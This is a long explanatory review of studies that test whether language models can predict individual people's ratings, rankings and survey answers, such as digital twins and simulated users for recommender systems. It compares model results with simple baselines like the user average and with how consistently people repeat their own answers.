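Having the model write a hypothetical review before giving a score raised the rank correlation in 15 of 24 comparisons. The gains were clearest for smaller models, and Gemma 3 12B overtook the larger Gemma 3 27B on all three datasets. Stronger models gained less consistently. On films, Claude Sonnet 4 improved, o3 barely changed and GPT-4.1 fell from 0.443 to 0.390.

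Ryu and Yanaka also added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. This lowered performance in five of six cases, although the instruction often helps with mathematics. In one example, a critic gave a Dracula film 1 out of 10. Gemma 3 12B predicted 7 when asked only for a score, and 3 when it first wrote a hostile review in the critic's style. With the step-by-step instruction, it listed the critic's likes and dislikes, wrote a milder review and predicted 8.

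Across the film cases, Gemma's predictions clustered around 6 and 7 when it gave only a score. Writing a review first spread them out, but reasoning step by step pulled many of them back towards the middle. Ryu and Yanaka suggest that listing likes and dislikes together may lead to a balanced score. The finding about step-by-step reasoning may not apply to models like o3, which reason without being told to and had the best rank correlations on films.

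Asking the two smaller models to summarize the person's usual scores or preferences first brought no consistent improvement either.

### Where a simple average wins

The study's most favourable results are for films. On books and recipes, no model had a lower RMSE than the user average in any of the three formats.

| Method | Books, rank correlation | Books, RMSE | Recipes, rank correlation | Recipes, RMSE |
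|---|---|---|---|---|
| User average | 0.353 | 1.13 | 0.270 | 0.65 |
| o3, scores only | 0.280 | 1.36 | 0.222 | 0.79 |
| o3, scores and reviews | 0.331 | 1.20 | 0.244 | 0.73 |
| o3, writes a review first | 0.368 | 1.15 | 0.215 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1, scores and reviews | 0.308 | 1.28 | 0.207 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, scores and reviews | 0.315 | 1.34 | 0.234 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B, scores and reviews | 0.298 | 1.18 | 0.241 | 0.71 |

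The models did little better on rank correlation. The one exception was o3, which scored 0.368 on books when it wrote a review first, against 0.353 for the user average. The difference is small and comes from a single run. Model size also mattered less than on films. With reviews in the prompt, Qwen3 8B had a lower RMSE than o3 on both books and recipes.

These ratings vary so little that any prediction far from the person's average is risky. Given only scores, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a book rating outside the range of the person's five past ratings in 119 of the 1,000 cases. Real ratings fell outside that range about as often (106 cases), but many of the model's out-of-range predictions were for the wrong books, and it had the highest RMSE of the eight models in that format (1.59).

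People's film ratings varied more, which gave the models more room to improve on the user average. In 183 of the 702 film cases, the real rating was outside the range of the person's five past scores. A language model can predict such a rating, while the user average never can. But with reviews in the prompt, o3 predicted a rating outside the range only 59 times, so it must have missed most of the 183.

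*Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also reports a negative result, using 1,000 Amazon ratings of books, clothing, kitchen goods and electronics. Simple averages of the user's past ratings and of the item's ratings had lower MAE and RMSE than three published prompting methods, including the one from Kang and colleagues. A shop that only wants the smallest error on data like these has little reason to pay for a language model.

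### Longer histories and newer models

Five reviews may be too few. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used Amazon customers with very long histories and put each customer's entire past record in a category into the prompt. For books, these records averaged 1,552 entries per customer across 89 customers. The models then predicted three of each customer's most recent ratings.

| Model | Books, MAE | Books, RMSE | Home and kitchen, MAE | Home and kitchen, RMSE |
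|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.330 | 0.624 | 0.261 | 0.551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.401 | 0.762 | 0.303 | 0.679 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.611 | 0.954 | 0.270 | 0.595 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.670 | 1.000 | 0.330 | 0.630 |

GPT-5's RMSE on books is about half of what o3 achieved in Ryu and Yanaka's test. The customers were different, so the gap may come from ratings that were easier to predict rather than from the newer model or the longer history. Zhang, Wei and colleagues compare models and ways of storing the history, but they don't include a user-average baseline, which would show how hard the task was.

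For a separate group of 323 customers, models predicted ratings of home and kitchen products either from the product information alone or with the customer's history in other categories. Adding past electronics reviews to the prompt reduced GPT-5's MAE from 0.43 to 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4's from about 0.9 to 0.55. Past book reviews helped much less. If the models had learned only how generously each customer rates, book reviews should have helped nearly as much, unless people judge books and home products by different standards. The difference suggests that the models also used customers' reviews or ratings of similar products.

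Some models also handled long histories poorly. Claude Sonnet 4's MAE on books fell from 0.670 to 0.371 when a memory system called A-Mem condensed the record into linked notes. GPT-5 did slightly better with the full record than with the notes. A weak score from a very long prompt may therefore reflect the model's handling of long text as much as its ability to predict taste. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

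Gupta included the missing baseline, but tested much smaller models. On MovieLens, the MAE was 0.94 for Qwen3-4B and 0.92 for Phi-4, against 0.84 for the mean of the same 24 ratings and 0.82 for their median. On coats, Phi-4 roughly matched the median (0.91 against 0.92), but Qwen3-4B did much worse (1.07). Even with longer histories, both models predicted film ratings less accurately than the mean or median, although the lack of titles put them at a disadvantage.

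Two other studies reached different conclusions about prompting. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a few examples, predicted ratings less accurately than a simulator trained for the task. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) compared predicted ratings with the hidden ratings of 500 users and found errors in the range of people's own inconsistency when they rate the same item twice. This result is encouraging, but it also needs to be compared with a baseline.

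Models can also be compared with people's forecasts of their own ratings. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 551 cases in which MovieLens members predicted how they would rate a film they hadn't seen and later rated it. Their forecasts were off by 0.61 stars on average and correlated at 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders trained on the site's data. GPT-5's average error on Amazon films and television in *MemoryCD* was smaller, at 0.52 stars. This is probably because the Amazon ratings were easier to predict, not because GPT-5 predicts people's ratings better than they can themselves.

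## How much of the agreement is specific to the individual?

A model can agree with a person on many questions without having any information about that person. If most readers give a book four or five stars, a prediction of four will be close for almost anyone. To find out how much of a model's accuracy depends on the individual, researchers need to compare its score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a predictor scores without any information about the person. The ceiling depends on how consistently people answer when asked the same question twice. The same reasoning applies to star ratings, but most studies that measure the floor or the ceiling use survey questions, so their exact figures may not carry over.

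### The floor

The broadest test is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mainly at Columbia University. The team preregistered 19 new studies, recording its plans in advance, and invited the people behind the Twin-2K-500 profiles to take part. 1,784 of them did at least one study. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. A digital twin of each participant answered the same questions. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text.

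The accuracy of one answer is

$$1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\text{range of the scale}},$$

where $y$ is the person's answer and $\hat{y}$ the twin's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six and scores 0.833. The researchers repeated the test with less information in the prompt, and also with random answers.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
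|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins with full profiles reached an accuracy of 0.748, which is less impressive than it sounds because random answers score 0.629. Always picking the midpoint of a scale would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly over it. The twins with full profiles beat random answers by 0.119, but the model achieved 0.105 of that with no personal information. Using the full profile was only 0.002 more accurate than using the demographic facts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

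The correlations make the profile look more useful. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was only 0.197, which explains about 4% of the variation between people, but it was still clearly higher than the 0.145 from demographics alone. The model without personal information scored above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.

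A profile can improve the correlation without improving accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins built only from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full profiles put the two people in the right order. One of the studies found a similar pattern for lack of control, where the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. A shop choosing which customers to tell about a new product could use the better ordering, even if the predicted scores were hardly more accurate.

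Newer models did not solve the problem. The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the best results came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature, which controls how random its output is, set to zero. This raised the correlation to 0.232 and accuracy to 0.752. A summary about a tenth as long as the full profile worked about as well.

Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins stay too close to the model's default answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full-profile twins differed by an average of 0.175 from the model without a profile, but by 0.252 from the real people. The second is stereotyping. According to the Scimex news release *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a twin may answer as an average "woman" instead of an individual woman. The third is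 representation bias, since the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The fourth is ideological bias. For example, the twins trusted other people more and viewed technology more favourably than the participants did. The last is hyper-rationality, since the twins knew more facts and made fewer reasoning mistakes than the participants.

### Two correlations that can disagree

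A better-known study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then put each person's full transcript in a model's prompt. Its first version reported correlations of 0.78 for personality traits and 0.66 for choices in economic games, far above the 0.197 in the Columbia mega-study.

Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, while Park's team calculated them across questions for each person. In an invented example that shows how much this matters, three readers rate four books, and a model predicts the same four ratings for every reader.

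| | Memoir | Thriller | Romance | Detective novel | Correlation with the model across books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Reader B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Reader C | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Model's prediction for every reader | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| Correlation with the model across readers | none | none | none | none | |

The model's predictions match each reader's ratings well because all three readers liked the memoir and the thriller more than the other two books. The predictions capture which books are popular, but they miss that Reader B will like the thriller more than Reader C will, because the model predicts the same ratings for every reader. The correlation across readers is then undefined, and the Columbia team counts it as zero.

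So a correlation across questions can be high even when a model has learned nothing about the individual. How to interpret a rating study therefore depends on which correlation it reports. The pooled rank correlations for films, books and recipes in Ryu and Yanaka's study mix differences between people with differences between items, because both vary from one case to the next.

An independent test found the same split in real data. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations across questions within one person were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and were no better than chance in about half of the tasks. In a second dataset, from the COVID-19 pandemic, correlations across people were again lower than those within one person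 for every model and task.

Simulations can correlate highly with people's answers across questions and still have errors about as large as those from guessing the same answer for everyone on each question. A revised version of the study by Park and colleagues, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, includes five economic games in which people make choices such as how much money to share. Simulations given only demographic facts correlated at 0.56 with people's choices. Their mean error was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice in each game.

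### The ceiling

People do not always give the same rating twice, and this inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose that a reader's rating of a book is a stable opinion $t$ plus a random error, which averages zero and has standard deviation $s$. The reader rates the book twice, with independent errors $e_1$ and $e_2$:

$$y_1 = t + e_1, \qquad y_2 = t + e_2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y_1 - y_2) = \operatorname{Var}(e_1 - e_2) = 2s^2.$$

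The difference between the two ratings therefore has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Researchers can't observe $t$, but they can estimate $s$ by asking people to rate the same items twice and dividing the standard deviation of the differences by $\sqrt{2}$. If that standard deviation is 0.7 stars, $s$ is about 0.5.

Now suppose a model predicts $\hat{y}$ before the reader rates the book. It can't know what the random error will be, so its expected squared error is

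$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat{y})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(t - \hat{y})^2\big] + s^2 \;\geq\; s^2.$$

Even a model that predicted the reader's stable opinion exactly would have an RMSE of $s$. Recommender researchers call this limit the magic barrier. Hill and colleagues raised the problem in 1995, in work on video recommendations. In 2009 Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver had people rate the same films in several sessions, and found RMSEs of 0.557 to 0.816 stars between sessions. Dividing these by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a barrier of about 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

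The best film RMSE in the comparison by Kang and colleagues was 0.885. If the users in that comparison were about as inconsistent as those in the 2009 study, between a fifth and two fifths of the squared error was unavoidable. This is a rough estimate, since the two studies used different people and films. The barrier also depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. The estimate of $s$ will be too small if people remember their first rating and repeat it, and too large if they have changed their minds.

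The derivation implies that a model can score better than human consistency. If a model copied the reader's earlier rating, its RMSE would be $s\sqrt{2}$, because the earlier rating also contains error. A model that predicted each reader's stable opinion exactly would have an RMSE of $s$, about 30% lower. But predicting the average opinion for everyone can also beat $s\sqrt{2}$. If readers' stable opinions of a book have a standard deviation of $d$, this method gives an RMSE of $\sqrt{s^2 + d^2}$, which is smaller than $s\sqrt{2}$ whenever $d$ is smaller than $s$. For a book that most people like about equally, the item average can therefore predict a reader's new rating better than the reader's own old rating can. *User Preference Induction* found that a model's errors were within the range of people's own inconsistency, but for this reason the finding does not show that the model's predictions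 reflected individual taste.

For surveys, the repeated answers come from Twin-2K-500, in which Toubia and colleagues used the fourth and last wave to repeat 88 questions from the earlier waves. People who had been randomly assigned one version of a question in the first wave saw the same version again, so a change in wording could not explain a change in their answers.

### Dividing by human consistency

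Many studies of digital twins divide the model's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. Park and colleagues popularized this in 2024. Their simulations matched 68.85% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Dividing the first number by the second gives 85%, which people often quote as though the model had captured 85% of each person.

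The division makes sense as a correction for noise, since a model shouldn't lose marks for failing to predict random changes. But it raises every score, including the score of a generic answer that is the same for everyone. A fairer measure would start at the floor:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{retest}} - A_{\text{floor}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. The revised version of the study makes this calculation possible, because it includes the accuracy of always giving the most common answer to each question.

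| Prediction | Accuracy | Divided by retest accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who always gives the most common answer would score 75% under the usual method without looking at anyone's profile. Demographics add almost nothing to that, but the interview and survey answers add a lot, and a model given both kinds of answers closes two thirds of the gap. This is strong evidence that the simulations contain information about individuals, which is harder to see after the usual division because the weak simulations then look nearly as good as the strong ones.

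The same calculation gives a much worse result for Twin-2K-500. Peng and colleagues reported that the original twins reached 88% of retest accuracy. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, they got 89.0% for the twins and 92.6% for a baseline that predicts each person's answer from other people's average answer to the question. The raw accuracies were 72.65 for the twins, 75.56 for the baseline and 81.63 for people's own repeated answers. The share of the gap closed is therefore about minus 48%.

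Two studies report similar headline figures, 92% and 89%, but one set of simulations did better than a generic answer and the other did worse. The headline figures alone don't show this difference. They also aren't directly comparable, because Park's team counted exact matches on the General Social Survey, while the Twin-2K-500 test gives partial credit for near misses, and the two studies used different models.

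### How much of the difference between people do models explain?

Ahn and colleagues measure the individual part directly. For each question, they subtract the average human answer from both the person's answer and the model's prediction. What remains is how far the person departs from the average, and how far the model expected them to. The squared correlation between the two is the share of individual variation that the model explains:

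$$R^2 = \operatorname{Corr}^2\!\left(y_{pi} - \bar{y}_i,\; \hat{y}_{pi} - \bar{y}_i\right).$$

Here $p$ is the person, $i$ the question and $\bar{y}_i$ the average human answer. A model that predicts the average for everyone gets no credit.

The first version of the study reported that models explained 3.05% of this variation in the mega-study, against a ceiling of 53.6%. The revised version gives 4.44% and 61.2%. The ceiling is based on people's repeated answers to 49 questions in Twin-2K-500. The model's figure is higher mainly because the revision uses the twins run at temperature zero, and random variation in a model's output can only obscure the information it carries about a person. The revised study covers four datasets and reports accuracy out of 100.

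| Data and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia mega-study, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| American election surveys, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| 40 social science studies, fine-tuned Qwen model | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

In all four comparisons, the average answer was more accurate than the model. The margin was small, one to three points, but the average answer uses no information about the person. In the last row, both accuracies were calculated from the same answers, but the share of individual variation was calculated from a smaller set.

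Comparing 5% with 61% slightly overstates how far the models are behind people. A perfect predictor of people's stable views would explain 61.2% of the variance, but a person's own earlier answer explains less because it is noisy too. Repeated answers correlated at 0.612, so the earlier answer explains about 37% (0.612 squared). A fairer comparison for Twin-2K-500 is therefore roughly 5% for the model and 37% for the person's own earlier answer, a ratio of about one to seven.

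The models' predictions do reflect something specific to the individual, but only weakly. In the first version of the study, Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the mega-study profiles to other participants 10,000 times. The best of those runs explained 0.028% of the variation, about a hundredth of what the correct profiles explained.

Most of what the models miss is how individuals react to particular questions. In the Twin-2K-500 answers, people's general tendency to answer high or low accounted for only 6.4% of individual variation, stable reactions to particular questions for 54.8%, and noise for the remaining 38.8%. The model recovered about 10% of those stable reactions, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%.

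The proportions may be very different for star ratings. A user's average rating, which reflects only how generously they rate overall, was hard to beat as a predictor for books and recipes. General tendencies therefore probably matter more there than in a survey covering topics as different as vaccines and taxes. But a recommender still has to predict how a user will react to particular items.

### In defence of digital twins

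Supporters of digital twins argue that the average human answer is in one respect an unfair baseline, because someone has to collect the human answers first. A model can make a prediction for a new question, which has no average yet. Ahn and colleagues note that another research team left such baselines out of its comparison for this reason. The objection is strong for a survey that nobody has run or a book that nobody has reviewed, but weak for a product that already has hundreds of ratings, as is usual in the public review data.

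The profiles may also contain less useful information than their length suggests. To check this, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the same profiles together with real answers to each new question. Its correlation across people stayed below 0.29, even when it was trained on as many as 650 participants. The twins matched the correlation XGBoost reached with about 180 participants, without seeing any answers to the new question. By this comparison, 0.20 is a fairly good result on a very hard task. The twins did worse on accuracy, matching only XGBoost trained on about 75 participants.

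The models may not have used everything in the profiles, however. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple regression on the profiles, and it explained 15.35% of individual variation in Twin-2K-500 and 9.00% in the mega-study, two to three times as much as the language models. Like XGBoost, the regression learned from other people's answers to the same question, which the language models did not have. So the comparison can't show whether the language models used the profiles badly or just lacked examples of how profiles relate to answers.

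The strongest evidence for digital twins comes from the revised study by Park and colleagues, which repeats some of the Columbia team's tests with richer profiles. Simulations given only demographic facts behaved much as the Columbia team described. They agreed with a simulation that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61% of the time. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the uninformed simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. They also agreed with the person slightly more often than with a prediction from demographics, which reverses the stereotyping result. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer profiles closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic simulations and the real answers. None of the eight distortions fully disappeared, and hyper-rationality hardly changed.

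Peng and colleagues object that the interview transcripts from the 2024 study are not public, so outsiders can't tell how far the interviews overlap with the test questions. The study's revised version partly answers this by estimating that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. These estimates suggest that the simulations were accurate partly because the interviews and the survey overlap. The mega-study's questions, by contrast, were about new situations that the profiles mostly didn't cover.

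The profile's relevance to the question may therefore matter more than its length. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But a life story may reveal little about how someone divides money, and on the economic games even predictions from the full interview and survey answers had an error of 0.29, no better than predicting the average choice. Zhang and Ma found that a selection of closely related answers predicted personality test answers nearly as well as the full profile, and sometimes better. In Twin-2K-500, the model captured far more of people's individual reactions on ten policy questions than on the rest, which is consistent with the profiles recording party and ideology.

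In the earlier test, GPT-5 predicted ratings of home products better when given electronics reviews than when given book reviews, which suggests the same thing. But that test had no user average as a baseline and no repeated ratings to estimate the highest possible agreement, so it can't show how much of GPT-5's agreement with customers was specific to each of them.

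## Do models rank options as the person would?

A model can get every rating wrong and still rank books perfectly, like the earlier one that predicted one star too low each time. The order may be all that matters for a recommender, because customers see a list of products, not the predicted scores. Otero and Parapar explain in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* that researchers largely stopped judging recommenders by their rating errors after finding that smaller errors didn't always produce better lists.

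Researchers may test whether a model puts four options in the order that one person would, or whether hundreds of simulated people together rank products in the order that real customers would. Models are much better at matching a group's ranking than an individual's.

### Scoring a ranking

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as the person. Kendall's tau, written $\tau$, uses the same counts but runs from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. With $n$ options, $C$ pairs in the right order and $D$ in the wrong order,

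$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Suppose a reader ranks a memoir first, then a thriller, a romance and a detective novel, and a model swaps the memoir and the thriller. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 83% and its Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. But it puts the wrong book first, which matters a lot if a shop recommends only one book.

Often researchers know one item that a person chose but not how they would rank the alternatives. They can mix that item with others, ask the model to rank them all, and count how often the chosen item lands in the top $N$. This is the hit rate. If $k_t$ is the position of the chosen item in test $t$, and there are $T$ tests,

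$$\text{HR@}N = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[k_t \le N].$$

With 20 candidates, a random order gives a hit rate of $N/20$. The hit rate also depends on what the other 19 items are. A crime novel is easier to find among gardening manuals than among other crime novels, so hit rates from different candidate sets aren't comparable.

### Ranking four AI assistants

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four AI assistants side by side, without knowing which was which, and rank them. All four were Llama models: a standard version, one with information about the user in its prompt, one fine-tuned on many people's preferences, and one fine-tuned to adapt to each person. Participants did this for four kinds of conversation, including one about their values and one about their emotional wellbeing.

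GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographics, a description of their values and their own statement of how an AI should behave. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the assistants. In the other, it held its own conversations with the assistants before ranking them. The results cover 1,855 matched rankings from 497 people.

| Source of the ranking | Kendall's tau | Picked the person's favourite |
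|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings of the assistants | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Random order | 0 | 25% |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.22 means GPT-4o put 61% of pairs in the right order, and a tau of 0.11 means about 56%. The human figure comes from comparing each person's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same session. People might agree less with a ranking they made weeks earlier, so the gap between GPT-4o and a true retest could be smaller.

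The study has no baseline that predicts the same favourite for everyone. Its reported odds imply that the personalised assistant came first in about a third of the human rankings, so always picking it would have done about as well as GPT-4o, which scored 32.3%. Only the version that was given the real conversations clearly did better, which suggests that it used information about how each person's conversations went.

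The order of the assistants in the prompt also heavily influenced GPT-4o's rankings. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first assistant best in 44.9% of cases and the last one best in 7.2%. People ranked the assistant in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Giving GPT-4o the participant's real opening message didn't noticeably improve its accuracy.

The simulations did much better at the group level. Kirk and colleagues estimated each assistant's overall appeal from the human rankings and from the simulated ones, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. However, these correlations rest on only four assistants, and the version that read the real conversations reversed the top two. People only slightly preferred one of those two to the other, so the mistake was easy to make, but a company relying on that version to choose between them would have picked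 the wrong one.

### Finding the item a person chose

In *AgentRecBench*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models 20 items to rank, one from the user's real history and 19 with which the user had no recorded contact. Their score averages how often the real item ranked in the top one, top three and top five, so random ordering would score 15%, the mean of 5%, 15% and 25%. They tested a simple prompt and several agents, which are language models with added steps such as planning or looking up information. The three strongest agents had come top in the AgentSociety Challenge.

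| Method | Amazon | Goodreads | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Simple prompt, Qwen 72B | 39.0 | 15.7 | 3.7 |
| Best result from any agent and model | 69.0 | 56.3 | 7.7 |

Matrix factorization and LightGCN, a neural recommender, both score 15.0 on all three sites in the benchmark. Shang and colleagues explain that this is the chance score, as neither model learned anything useful from such sparse data. Any lead the agents have in this test is therefore only a lead over chance.

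A second test, which used only recent activity, is a better comparison because both recommenders did learn. The table gives results for three months of activity and for one week, with all agents running on Qwen.

| Method | Amazon, 3 months / 1 week | Goodreads, 3 months / 1 week | Yelp, 3 months / 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 38.4 / 49.5 | 17.7 / 21.3 | 42.0 / 65.9 |
| LightGCN | 32.3 / 59.1 | 18.0 / 22.3 | 31.6 / 68.9 |
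| Best agent | 53.0 / 57.3 | 63.0 / 55.7 | 11.3 / 9.0 |

The agents were far better on Goodreads and far worse on Yelp. One reason for the Yelp result may be that the winning agent used only a business's ID, name, star rating and number of reviews, and not its location. Location matters a great deal for restaurants, and a trained recommender can pick it up indirectly from which places the same customers visit.

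But missing information can't fully explain the Yelp scores, because a model with no useful information should score about 15%, and every agent scored well below that. Something must have led the models to rank the real choice near the bottom. They may have favored businesses with better ratings than the ones people actually visit, but the study doesn't test this.

High hit rates are also hard to interpret. The test counts any item from the person's history as correct, even if they hated it. An agent could also use popularity to pick the right item, because the randomly drawn alternatives are often obscure, and the winning agent could see how many ratings each Amazon product had. The benchmark has no baseline that ranks items by popularity alone, so it can't show how much of the 69% came from knowing the user.

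### Ranking recommender systems

A developer comparing versions of a recommender may only want to know which is best for users overall. Otero and Parapar tested whether simulated ratings could answer that question. For each of 500 MovieLens users, they gave Llama 4 Scout a summary of the user's tastes, the user's past ratings, or both, and had it predict the user's hidden ratings. They then ranked 31 recommenders once with the real ratings and once with the predicted ones, using two standard measures of list quality.

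| Information about the user | MAE in stars | Tau between the two rankings of recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| Taste summary | 1.11 | 0.93 and 0.98 |
| Past ratings | 0.62 | 0.95 and 0.99 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.96 and 1.00 |

The predictions were often wrong by around a star, but they put the recommenders in almost the same order as the real ratings did. The most accurate predictions didn't give the best order, though the difference was small, equivalent to one or two pairs of recommenders changing places.

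These results probably make the model look better than it is. It rated only films that the user had rated, and both rankings treated all other films as irrelevant, so recommenders scored points in both for finding films from the same list. Even a model that gave every film on that list four stars might have produced a similar ranking, and the study doesn't include such a baseline.

When the model also rated films that the recommenders had suggested but the user hadn't rated, tau fell to between 0.77 and 0.82. Otero and Parapar argue that the drop isn't necessarily bad, because the original ranking unfairly penalizes good suggestions that nobody had rated. That's reasonable, but without real ratings of those films, nobody can tell which order is more accurate.

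*UserArena* (2026) gives a firmer answer by comparing simulations with a real A/B test, in which a shop ranked products differently for two groups of customers. The best simulator, given 10,000 simulated customers, reproduced 71% of the real difference in click rates. Five others reproduced between 0.4% and 30%, while two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated the difference. A simulator can thus identify the better ranking system and still badly mislead a shop about whether the improvement is worth the cost. The test covered only one pair of systems, so even identifying the better one is weak evidence that a simulator can do so reliably.

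### Ranking products before launch

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tested simulated customers on 57 surveys about proposed personal care products. The team came from PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive. In the surveys, 9,300 Americans had each looked at one product and rated how likely they were to buy it on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then had GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash play people with the same demographics and gave it the same product descriptions.

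When the researchers asked for a number, the models usually answered 3, although most real customers answered 4 or 5. So the researchers asked for a short written reaction instead and turned it into a score. They wrote five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale, ranging from an unlikely purchase to a likely one. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the reaction was to each anchor. If $g_r$ is the similarity to the anchor for score $r$, and $g_{\min}$ is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability of that score is

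$$p_r = \frac{g_r - g_{\min}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(g_k - g_{\min})}.$$

Suppose the similarities for scores 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.50. Subtracting the lowest, 0.30, from each leaves 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to 0.70. Dividing each by 0.70 gives probabilities of 0%, 7%, 21%, 43% and 29%, and an average score of 3.93. The researchers repeated this with six sets of anchors and averaged the results.

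The study compared the simulated and real answers on their spread and on the order in which they ranked the products. For the order, it correlated the simulated and real average scores across the 57 products, then divided the result by the correlation between two random halves of the human participants. The table shows results for products presented as images.

| Model and method | Similarity of the spread of answers (0 to 1) | Product ranking, as a share of human consistency |
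|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, number only | 0.26 | 82% |
| GPT-4o, written reaction and anchors | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini, number only | 0.39 | 80% |
| Gemini, written reaction and anchors | 0.80 | 91% |
| Gemini, same method without demographics | 0.91 | 16% |

Asking for a number gave a poor spread of answers but a fairly good ranking, because the occasional 2s and 4s went to the right products. With the demographics removed, the simulated customers liked nearly everything, as the real ones did, but they scored good products barely higher than bad ones. Even with the best of the six anchor sets, the ranking reached only 50% of human consistency.

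As with digital twins, dividing by human consistency raises the headline figure. The actual correlation between GPT-4o's product averages and the real ones was 0.72. The study's term for the human benchmark, "test–retest reliability", is also slightly misleading, since the two halves contained different people, so nobody answered twice. 100% isn't a true maximum either, because each half has its own sampling noise.

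A conventional machine-learning model, trained on half of the surveys, reached 65% using only demographics and each product's category, price tier and source. The language models did better, which suggests that they learned something from the product descriptions.

Each person in the study rated one product, so there were no individual rankings to predict. The surveys recorded what people said they would buy rather than what they bought. The simulations failed to reproduce some differences by gender, region and ethnicity. Maier and colleagues adjusted the anchors by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new ones.

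*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tested the scoring method on 69 cases and found that anchors in everyday wording raised accuracy by 29 percentage points over anchors in formal wording. The method gave the exact score in 65% to 77% of cases and came within one point in at least 91%.

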